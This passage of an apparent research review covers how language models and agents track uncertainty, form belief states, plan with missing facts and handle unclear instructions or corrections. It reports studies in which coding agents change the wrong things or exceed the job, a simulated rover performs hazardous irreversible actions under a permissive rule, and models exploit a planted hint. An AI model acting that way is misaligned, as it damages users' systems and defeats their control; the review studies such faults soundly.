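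Early confidence can also mean that a model has taken a shortcut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, told two small models that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. They used early confidence to identify the answers that were correct only because of this hint. The detection scores were 0.78 and 0.80 on maths and 0.64 and 0.71 on code, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. High early confidence is therefore a useful warning, but an easy question can produce it too.

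In all these experiments, the model had the relevant facts before it began to reason. None of them tests whether a model that has settled on an answer will revise it when it receives new information, such as a falling barometer reading or a user's clarification.

### Attempts to change when a model settles

Adding text to a model's reasoning can easily overturn its preference. Okcu and colleagues inserted into the maze reasoning a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed the runner-up move to be correct. When the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched its preference to the runner-up. When the probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

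The inserted sentence contained no evidence about the maze, so the switch looks more like suggestibility than good revision. The model also had to answer immediately afterwards, and might have switched back with more reasoning. Changing the model's activations directly was much less effective. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push, and replacing the activations of up to 12 tokens succeeded in 20.8%.

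Hiremath and Hiremath propose stopping the reasoning when stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of accuracy by more than 0.10. They haven't tested this rule. In their results, the model was overconfident by much more than 0.10 at every length, so with an accurate estimate, the rule would usually stop it at the first check, even if more reasoning would have corrected the answer. They suggest estimating accuracy from agreement between samples, but that estimate would be wrongly high on the car-wash question.

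Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to train models to settle on an answer later. They stop each piece of reasoning at six evenly spaced points, from the beginning to the end, and measure how often the model gives the correct answer at each one. They multiply the six rates by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, respectively, and subtract a multiple of the sum from the GRPO advantage.

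If the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time at every point, the total is 0 and the advantage doesn't change. If the share of correct answers rises evenly from 0% to 100%, the total is −0.70, and subtracting it from the advantage makes the model more likely to reason that way in future.

On a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's pass@1 from 19.1% to 61.1% and its pass@128, which reflects coverage, from 24.0% to 81.2%. Some of the gain came from partial credit, since a wrong final answer can still earn a bonus if the model was right at an intermediate point. When Gai and colleagues applied the new term only to correct responses, pass@1 still rose by 24 points. Gains elsewhere were smaller. For example, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions.

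The method delays the choice of an answer but still favours ending with a single one. That suits Countdown, where more work can reveal the solution, but it could do harm on questions about uncertain events. In the earlier 70/30 class, if the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart however long it reasons, keeping its answers at 70% A and 30% B throughout earns no bonus from the new term. If it instead drifts evenly from 70/30 to always answering A, it gets a bonus of 0.21 on the A problems and a penalty of 0.21 on the B problems. At full weight, the model gains about 0.08 on average for becoming certain without learning anything.

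## Agents that track several possible states of the world

Unlike a model solving a self-contained problem, an agent gets new information after every step, so it has to keep updating its belief state. Researchers have built belief states from exact probabilities, weighted guesses, written claims and vectors.

### One update in the Tiger problem

The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra described in 1998, is a standard small example. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses the usual payoffs of 10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger and −1 each time the agent listens.

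At the start, the agent gives the left door a 0.50 chance of hiding the tiger. It hears a growl from the left. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

(0.50 × 0.85) / (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second growl from the left raises it to

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the second growl had come from the right, the probability would have returned to 0.50.

When the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is −6.5 at p = 0.85 and about +6.7 at p = 0.97. An agent that acts on the most likely state opens a door after one growl and loses 7.5 on average, including the penalty for listening. If the agent instead waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, it listens about 2.7 times and gains about 4 on average, after the same penalty for each listen.

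### Giving a language model the exact belief

The Belief-State Engine is a separate program that calculates the probability of each possible state and shows a language model only those probabilities, without the history of observations behind them. These probabilities, called the belief state, contain everything in the history that bears on the choice, so two histories that lead to the same belief should lead to the same action. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the standard theory of planning under uncertainty then applies to the combined system, but their proof doesn't guarantee that the language model chooses well.

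GPT-4o with the engine found the treasure in 38 of 40 games and listened an average of 1.45 times per game. Two other versions, one that saw only the latest growl and one that kept its belief in words, each opened a door immediately in every game and found the treasure in 32.

The comparison favours the engine, because its probabilities account for growls being right 85% of the time and neither of the other prompts mentions this. The result was also unstable. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup on 25 of the games, the engine's version won only 21 (84%). They had planned six comparison methods but could afford to run only two.

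In a second task, the model had to break into a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. The version with a written belief had the highest average return, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The engine updates the belief exactly, but its model of this network treats only scans as informative, so a failed break-in doesn't change the belief even though it is evidence that the machine is secure.

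### Does a belief help more than a memory?

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a hand-built belief state that they could consult before acting. One test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the agent must find objects in cupboards, drawers and other places. The belief state starts by giving equal probability to every place the game can put the object, then rules out each place the agent searches.

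Two small open models did better with this belief state than with a memory that only recorded what they had already seen. But the belief state also contained the game's rules about where objects can be, which the memory lacked. In one task, an egg was in the rubbish bin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran out of steps searching cabinets and drawers, including some where the game never puts eggs. When given the list of possible places, it checked the more likely ones, then found the egg in the bin.

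In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed the game so that objects turned up in some places much more often than in others. To isolate the value of the probabilities, they gave two versions of the agent the same list of possible places but included the probabilities for only one. Both versions eventually solved about the same share of tasks, but the one with probabilities solved them sooner. With five possible places and the distribution used in the experiment, searching the most likely place first finds the object after 2.0 attempts on average, compared with 3 for a random order.

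The belief state helped the stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, less in ALFWorld, where the model already solved most tasks and became only slightly faster. It helped Sonnet much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the area in front of it.

### Hypotheses from a model, plans from a search

The hand-built beliefs and the Belief-State Engine both need a list of possible states in advance. A household robot told to "prepare the kitchen for a party" has no such list, because it knows neither which objects the person wants nor what is in the closed cabinets. In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes the possibilities. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a problem like Tiger.)

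The model first generates sets of objects that might satisfy the request, gives each set a confidence, and assigns each object a destination. For every object outside the robot's view, it then generates several possible locations, each with a confidence. Each complete combination is one hypothesis, or "particle", weighted in proportion to the product of its confidences.

Suppose a person asks for something hot to drink. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting tea and 0.3 to coffee. It also assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tea being in the cabinet, 0.4 to the tea being in a drawer, and 1 to the coffee being in the cabinet.

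| Hypothesis | Weight | After the robot finds neither in the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, in the cabinet | 0.42 | ruled out |
| Tea, in the drawer | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Coffee, in the cabinet | 0.30 | ruled out |
| New hypotheses from the model | | 0.72 |

The program removes every hypothesis that contradicts what the robot sees. If the total weight of the remaining hypotheses drops below a threshold such as 0.3, the program prompts the model for new ones to fill the missing weight. The robot can therefore recover when its original list didn't include the true state. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because a state with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

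Removing particles is a crude version of particle filtering, a standard method. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) applies the full method to the Tiger problem. At first, half of the particles have the tiger on the left, and after one growl from the left, about 85% do.

A search program then chooses the robot's action by simulating future actions and observations across all the hypotheses. This lets it identify actions, such as opening a drawer, that are worthwhile under several hypotheses. The language model writes a simple default policy for these simulations once, as code, so the search doesn't have to call the model at every step.

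Tang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens. The best agent in which GPT-4.1 chose the actions itself succeeded in about 40% of tasks, and Tru-POMDP did much better. Tru-POMDP did substantially worse when it kept only the most likely hypothesis, and worse still when GPT-4.1 generated a flat list of complete hypotheses in one query. The model made up poor hypotheses in that list, which suggests that having several helps only if they are good enough.

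The worst version gave GPT-4.1 the weighted hypotheses and asked it to pick the next action, without a search. This is close to the Belief-State Engine's design. In Tiger, a model can choose well by comparing immediate payoffs, since opening a door has a higher expected payoff than listening once the probability that the door is safe passes 0.90. Rearranging a kitchen takes many dependent steps, and a model with an accurate belief state still has to work out their order.

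The test probably favours guesses from a language model. GPT-4o generated the tasks and chose plausible starting places for the objects. GPT-4.1 is a related model, so its guesses may be more accurate in these kitchens than in real ones. The simulated robot also sees perfectly into every open space, and its actions never fail.

### How LAMB updates its hypotheses

In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to form and update its own hypotheses. The agent uses the open model Qwen3-8B and stores its belief state as vectors. A shared "common" vector is meant to hold what the agent has learned so far, and eight weighted "delta" vectors are meant to hold how the hypotheses differ.

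After every action, the belief state goes through four steps:

1. Each hypothesis, combined with the common vector, gives a probability to the result that the action had.
2. The program takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average over all hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicted the result better than average gets a positive score.
3. The common vector takes in the action and its result. Each delta takes in the same information plus its own score.
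4. A small neural network rates each updated hypothesis, and the program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.

The Tiger problem shows how this relates to Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and "tiger on the left" gives a growl from the left a probability of 0.85, while "tiger on the right" gives it 0.15. The logarithms are −0.16 and −1.90, with an average of −1.03, so the scores are +0.87 and −0.87. If the network used these scores as its ratings, the weights would be

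e^0.87 / (e^0.87 + e^−0.87) ≈ 0.85

and 0.15, the same as the exact update from even odds. But the network learns its own ratings, and nothing forces them to match Bayes' rule. The old weights don't enter the calculation either, so earlier evidence counts only if the vectors have retained it.

### Why averaging would destroy the hypotheses

Ding and colleagues use the example of a mug that is either in a cabinet or in the sink. One hypothesis puts it in the cabinet and the other in the sink, with equal weight. Averaging them gives each place a probability of 0.5 and, as with the two suppliers, loses the link between the facts. Anyone who then treats the facts as independent gives half of the probability to impossible results:

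| Where the mug is | Hypotheses kept apart | Averaged fact by fact |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sink only | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Averaging the vectors carries a similar risk, since a point halfway between "cabinet" and "sink" may not represent either place.

LAMB therefore passes each hypothesis to the language model separately, with a signal for its weight. The model receives eight vectors for the hypotheses and four for the common information, however long the task has lasted. Ding and colleagues didn't test a version that averages the hypotheses, so the argument against averaging is purely mathematical.

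### LAMB's results

The agent learned from expert players' actions. It also used labels from the simulator to learn to predict the results of actions and facts about the hidden state, such as where an object is. It doesn't need those labels after training.

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments, measure the share of tasks solved. BabyAI and the survival game Crafter measure progress towards goals. The closest competitor is *PABU* (2026), an agent that keeps a written summary of its progress and selected observations. All figures are percentages. The ALFWorld figures count tasks solved within 30 steps.

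| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.60 | 58.64 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.57 | 32.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.79 | 6.82 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, untrained, with full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.32 | 50.91 |

Gemini-3-Flash, a fast commercial model from 2025, solved more ALFWorld tasks than LAMB without any training on the game. LAMB led on the other three tests. Crafter had only ten test runs, so its scores are less certain. A capable model given the whole history can evidently do well without a separate belief state, at least in games short enough for the history to fit. LAMB's main advantage may be that it reads far fewer tokens, about 4,000 per ALFWorld task compared with about 297,000 for the untrained Qwen3-8B with full history.

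Ding and colleagues retrained the agent with parts missing and tested each version on the same 200 ALFWorld tasks:

| Version | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full LAMB | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| No separate hypotheses | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| No common vector | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| No simulator labels for the hidden state | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| No belief state shown to the model | 80.0% | 82.0% |
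| Twelve unstructured vectors instead | 46.5% | 51.5% |

The separate hypotheses added 5 points at 50 steps, or ten tasks out of 200. This gain is modest, and retraining could change it. The agent solved 82% of tasks with no belief state, so most of ALFWorld doesn't test the ability to track alternatives.

The last row doesn't show that a well-trained unstructured memory would need separate hypotheses, though it looks like the strongest evidence for LAMB's structure. The model did far worse with the unstructured vectors than with no belief state, so the vectors must have given it misleading information, perhaps because training failed.

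Some of LAMB's advantage over PABU comes from remembering failures. In ALFWorld, about 20% of PABU's actions repeated a failed attempt without fixing its cause, while LAMB never did this. A summary may record an attempt but not its failure. An agent with a single hypothesis could also avoid repeating failed attempts if it had a better memory.

### Do the hypotheses really differ?

Training could make all eight deltas represent the same thing. To check whether this had happened, Ding and colleagues fed each delta by itself to the language model and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every layer. They compared all 28 pairs of deltas in 12 game situations. On average, two deltas shared 74% of these tokens at the first layer and 31% at the last.

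This rules out eight identical vectors, but it doesn't show that the vectors represent eight different states of the world. Each delta starts from slightly different random values and has its own trained adapter, so the deltas could produce different tokens for reasons unrelated to the game. Two vectors can also produce different words for the same place.

One recorded episode, in which the agent looks for a bowl, is more informative. The hypotheses move away from drawers the agent has found empty and towards places it hasn't searched. Once it sees bowls on a desk, the three hypotheses shown all place the bowl there. Useful hypotheses should differ like this while the agent is unsure and agree once it finds out. A full test would measure this over many episodes and compare the hypotheses' weights with where the objects were. LAMB already learns to predict such facts from each hypothesis,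 so the test should be feasible, but Ding and colleagues report no calibration or Brier score for the weights.

The agent doesn't seem to need many hypotheses. With somewhat less training data, it solved 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks within 50 steps with four hypotheses, 94.0% with eight and 93.5% with sixteen, a difference of at most four tasks. The best number remains uncertain because the number of vectors for shared information changed along with the number of hypotheses, and no test used only two hypotheses.

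### Written beliefs and latent beliefs

In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an agent playing text games expresses its uncertainty in words, as Murphy's forecaster does. One small language model writes a list of claims about the game and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model reads the list and chooses an action, and reinforcement learning trains both together. When Singh and colleagues allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the average success rate across three games fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B, and from 72.8% to 68.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. Degrees of certainty therefore seem to help an agent even when it expresses them only in words.

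The labels weren't very accurate, however. Converted to probabilities, they had a Brier score of 0.40 at the start of a game and 0.28 by step 14. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% for every claim, although Singh and colleagues describe the 0.28 as well below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The scores are poor partly because their conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of about 0, so labeling a true claim "unknown" gets the worst possible score.

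In Ding and colleagues' tests, LAMB beat both agents that store beliefs as text, scoring 92.5% on ALFWorld against Agent-BRACE's 30.5%. But the agents also differ in their training. Nobody has yet compared written and latent hypotheses using the same model and training data, so these results can't show that vectors are the better format.

The designs also differ in what they need and in whether a person can check their beliefs:

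| Design | What it needs | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | A list of states, with exact probabilities for the effects of actions and for observations | The probability of every state |
| Tru-POMDP | Rules for actions, observations and rewards, and a model that guesses well | A weighted list of possible scenes and goals |
| Agent-BRACE | Many practice games and a judge that checks the claims | Claims with certainty labels |
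| LAMB | Expert actions and, ideally, simulator labels | Vectors, which need a decoder |

For most real problems, the Belief-State Engine's requirements are the hardest to meet. Six machines with two conditions each give 64 states, and each further machine doubles the number. A language model might supply the missing probabilities, and *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses one to help write a program that models the environment. Errors in that program would lead to errors in the belief state. LAMB doesn't need the world to be specified by hand, but it gets its best results only with a simulator or another source of the hidden facts. Without those facts as labels, it still solved 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks, but nothing then trains its hypotheses to represent states of the world.

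A readable belief state is most useful when the agent's actions depend on it. The Belief-State Engine's language model receives no other record of past events, and Tru-POMDP's search calculates directly from its hypotheses, so a person who reads these beliefs can see what the agent based its choice on. Someone could train a decoder to turn LAMB's vectors into text, but like the probes in the maze, it might recover information that the agent doesn't use.

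## Planning with missing facts and unclear instructions

An agent with a good belief state still has to decide how much its plan should rely on facts it hasn't confirmed. It can guess the missing facts, try to find them out, or prepare for more than one possibility. It faces the same choice when it isn't sure what the user meant.

### Guess ahead or look first

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared aggressive and conservative planning agents. Aggressive agents assume a value for every unknown fact, plan all the way to the goal, and replan only when the environment rejects an action. Conservative agents use only facts they have observed or been given in the task description. They plan as far as those facts allow, such as into the next unexplored room, and then plan again. Hybrid agents either choose between the two approaches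 or start aggressive and become conservative after a set number of failures.

One set of 100 problems came from Coin Collector, a text game with nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents also received ten hints, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases. The table averages the results for DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B when each model wrote the actions itself. A failed attempt is a round of planning that ended in a rejected action.

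| Agent | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, no hints | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Conservative, no hints | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Hybrid that turns conservative, with hints | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

With hints, the aggressive agents made about 40% fewer model calls than the conservative ones. Without hints, they made only 13% fewer and still failed nearly three times per problem. As the route to the coin got longer, the conservative agents needed more calls and the aggressive agents failed more often.

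The other 100 problems were household tasks based on ALFWorld, where a model can use common sense to guess where things are. The two models that attempted all 100 solved nearly all of them with either approach. The aggressive agents made about a third fewer calls and failed more often. Results were much worse when the model wrote a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program to solve. In that version, the aggressive agents solved 75% and 26% of the tasks. The conservative agents solved 63% and 30% and had more failed attempts.

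The 40% saving probably overstates the benefit of guessing. The conservative agents never received the hints, because Huang, Cao and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment. A cautious agent that used the hints only to decide where to look first might also have made fewer calls. The hints were also always accurate, because the researchers calculated them from the same 100 problems. Rejected moves did no harm, so the experiment measures how often agents make mistakes but not how harmful those mistakes would be.

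Huang, Cao and colleagues also conclude that models treat stated probabilities nearly as facts. Their evidence is that the aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions copied many of the likelier connections from the hints as if they were certain. But the format can't express probabilities, and an agent that must write down one value does best to write the likelier one. Gemini's behavior is better evidence of misplaced trust. It sometimes reasserted a likely connection after seeing that it was absent, and it contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with hints, compared with 0.47 without them. The other two models showed no such increase.

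Treating probabilities as facts does more damage in longer plans. If a route needs three connections that each independently exist with probability 0.84, the route has only a 0.84³ ≈ 59% chance of working.

### Conformant and contingent plans

Planning researchers distinguish two kinds of plan that allow for missing facts. A conformant plan is a single sequence of actions that works in every possible case, so the agent doesn't need to observe which case is real. A contingent plan has if-then branches, so its later actions depend on what the agent observes.

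Suppose someone has to open a shed that is a ten-minute walk from the house. The shed has either an old lock (probability 0.7) or a new one. Each lock needs a different key, both keys are in the house, and finding the second key takes an extra minute.

| Plan | What the person does | Minutes if the lock is old | Minutes if it is new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Takes the key for the old lock and returns for the other if it doesn't fit | 10 | 30 | 16 |
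| Conservative | Walks over to see the lock, then fetches the right key | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Conformant | Takes both keys and tries one after the other | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Contingent | Takes both keys, looks at the lock and uses the right one | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The conformant and contingent plans are both hedged, because the person spends a minute to be ready for either lock. The aggressive planner leaves the second key behind because it assumes the lock is old. It can replan when the key doesn't fit, but by then the other key is ten minutes away. The conservative planner avoids the wrong assumption but doesn't prepare for what it might find. Like keeping both the field and the hall, taking both keys is worthwhile only if the extra preparation is small enough. If the second key took more than six minutes to find, taking one key would be faster on average.

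The conformant plan also depends on mistakes being harmless. If the wrong key could jam the lock, trying both keys would be unsafe, but the contingent plan would still work because the person looks before turning a key.

This sort of preparation can't help in Coin Collector. The agent can only move between rooms and take the coin, so it has nothing useful to bring along.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) shows how a program can search for branching plans. In one example, the agent should check a switch and then walk to whichever door is open, which no single sequence of actions can express. The program pairs a main plan with an alternative and simulates many possible futures up to a branching point. It then sorts the futures into two groups by what the agent would observe. The agent couldn't tell the futures within a group apart, so it has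 to follow the same plan in all of them. For each group, the program picks the plan that reaches the goal sooner in total across the group's futures. The program uses a learned model of its environment, not a language model.

### Checking before a step that can't be undone

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned repairs and deliveries for a rover at a simulated Moon base, and a separate program decided which of the model's proposed actions to allow. The inventory records could be wrong, and some mistakes were permanent. Removing a module from a live power unit would damage the connector for good, and the rover couldn't take back cargo it had handed over.

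The researchers compared three rules for allowing actions. An optimistic rule allows any action unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. A cautious rule requires the rover to verify every precondition first. Their mixed rule applies the optimistic rule to actions the rover can reverse and the cautious rule to those it can't.

In 58 runs under the mixed rule, the model proposed 19 irreversible actions without checking their preconditions, and the researchers inserted four more. The program held back all 23, and the rover did nothing hazardous. In 36 runs under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. Six of the eight occurred in runs where the researchers had inserted a premature proposal.

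The mixed rule was also faster than checking everything. On the nine harder missions, its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under the cautious rule. Most checks before an irreversible action involved reading a single label, which took 5.7 seconds.

But on one delivery, the rover had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read the label, and it could read labels only with an empty gripper. It had to put the cargo down, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes. With a contingent plan made at the start, the rover would have read the label first. The mixed rule prevents harmful guesses, but it doesn't make the model plan its checks in advance.

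The rule's safety also depends on accurate sensors and on people having correctly listed the irreversible actions and their preconditions. That is easier at a simulated base with two kinds of irreversible action than on a company's computer network.

### Unclear instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding-agent set-ups on 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. Each job had 32 wordings with the same correct action. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in how far a mistake would spread.

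In runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the set-up. (The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs.) Wrong targets came mostly from vague references such as "the old one". Agents were barely less likely to act when the wording signalled widespread and permanent damage. The agents ran without a person approving each command, so people who review every step might catch many of these errors.

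*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the goal, context or constraints of 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the original instruction was to give an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version was to give a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce. Five models each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. All figures are percentages of runs.

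| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished within the rules | Estimate if someone had answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

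Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that one question would reveal everything missing from the instructions.

The zero for missing constraints overstates how badly the agents did, because they broke rules that nobody had told them about. In many cases they could have learned of these rules only by asking, which they rarely did. In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in roughly 10% of the unclear runs, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%.

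Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but the order reversed once the estimate accounted for answers to their questions. An agent with no stated goal more often notices that it has to ask, while an agent with a vague goal can choose an interpretation and continue. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", but could notice the gap when the detail was deleted.

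Pu and colleagues had a simulated user who knew the missing details answer the models' questions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 tool-use tasks, access to this user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, though the model had solved all of the original tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and rose from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its attempts and rose from 44% to 65%. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts and gained nothing, but its 79% success rate was the highest without the user's help. Models could evidently work out some of the missing details from the code.

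Older models hardly ever asked clarifying questions unless the prompt told them to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested them on shortened versions of 500 software problems. When the prompt required them to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

### Corrections that leave the first reading in place

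A user's clarification helps only if the model then drops its earlier guess. Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often make assumptions early in a long conversation and fail to recover when those assumptions are wrong. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what remains of a wrong assumption after the user explicitly corrects it.

In the opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model interprets the review as a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it chose for the board.

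The main experiment used 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Each began with an ambiguous request that a later message cleared up. To test whether order matters, the researchers also presented the same information in other ways. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Presentation | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
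| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. A preference for the most recent text wouldn't easily explain this, because the clarification came last in that order. The pattern resembles the way earlier text in a single chain of reasoning influences what follows, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Models that acknowledge a correction do not always act on it. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of replies and revised their work in 86.4%, so at least 7% of replies acknowledged the correction without acting on it. The gap between the two rates was 3 points on planning tasks. On writing tasks, the models revised their work more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0%). Across all tasks, the gap was 2.5 points for Pro and −3.3 for Flash, so the problem is mainly in coding.

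A likely reason is that an early assumption about code spreads into function definitions, data formats and the order of operations, so a local edit can't remove it. Coding answers also had the highest "contamination", a score for how much of the rejected interpretation remains in the final answer (0.256, compared with 0.125 for writing). But coding tasks may have been harder. The models succeeded on only 24.4% of them when the ambiguous request came first.

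*Ambig-SWE* describes a related fault in Qwen 3 Coder. The model often searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the user had told it which ones, as if following a fixed routine.

### Starting again after a correction

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In the rollback test, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions after the clarification and rebuild its answer from the corrected request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. These percentages are consistent with 40 trials per version, which would make the gain only four tasks.

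The two-phase policy prevents the early guess instead. The model first settles what is unclear and only then writes an answer, working from the clarified request. The researchers compared it with three other policies:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions and answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0 |

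This test was also small, since a figure like 27.3% could come from as few as 11 trials. Every task was ambiguous, so a policy of always asking could never lose points for a needless question. The researchers treat both remedies as checks on their explanation, not finished solutions. One of the two Gemini models also judged all the answers. Newer models may behave differently.

Telling a model to keep several hypotheses in mind raised contamination to 1.029, compared with 0.177 in an ordinary conversation. Some of the increase may come from the measure, because an answer that discusses several readings is bound to mention the rejected one. But success rates were also poor. When the number of hypotheses rose from one to five, Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.1%, while Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. The prompt apparently lacked a reliable way to remove a hypothesis once the user had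 ruled it out, whereas Tru-POMDP's program removes a hypothesis whenever the robot's observations contradict it.

When a model summarizes a conversation, it can drop the alternatives before any correction arrives. In a separate check, 62.5% of the models' summaries presented an open question as settled. Summaries still raised the overall success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, so it may be better to keep them and have the models mark which points are still open.

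### When to ask, proceed or prepare for both

Suppose a request has two readings, and the more likely one has probability p. If acting on the wrong reading causes a loss of w, then guessing the more likely one causes an average loss of (1 − p)w. A question that would settle which reading is right is worth asking if asking it causes a smaller loss than that, unless preparing for both readings causes an even smaller one.

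The table gives some invented examples in which the likelier reading has a probability of 80%. All costs are in minutes of someone's time.

| Task | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of proceeding | Cost of asking | Extra cost of preparing for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short email, user present | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long report, user present | 60 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| One-page summary, due before the user can reply | 60 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
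| Permanent deletion of files, user busy | 5,000 | 1,000 | 30 | impossible |

The agent should write the email without asking first, but ask about the report. It should prepare two versions of the summary, because it would miss the deadline if it waited for a reply. It should ask before deleting the files, even if the user is busy and the agent is 99% sure which files the user means, because guessing would still waste 50 minutes on average.

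When the agent proceeds on a guess, it should state its assumption so that the user can catch a mistake early. This works best for things that are easy to change, such as the tone of an email. In code, some parts can still rely on a wrong assumption after it has been corrected, so a wrong guess may do more harm than the time needed to fix it suggests. The agent therefore has a reason to ask about a data format sooner than about wording.

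An agent can also make a wrong guess easier to undo. If it moves the files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. It can also lose less time to asking if it asks early and does other useful work while it waits. The lunar rover needed permission from Earth to remove a working module, and a reply took about five minutes. In one run it sent the request and removed the failed module while it waited, a reversible step that the repair needed anyway.

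Models can ask fewer questions when the prompt suggests that the user's time is scarce. In one of Pu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt said the user was waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Access to the user raised the model's average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the other 124, so the model seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions.

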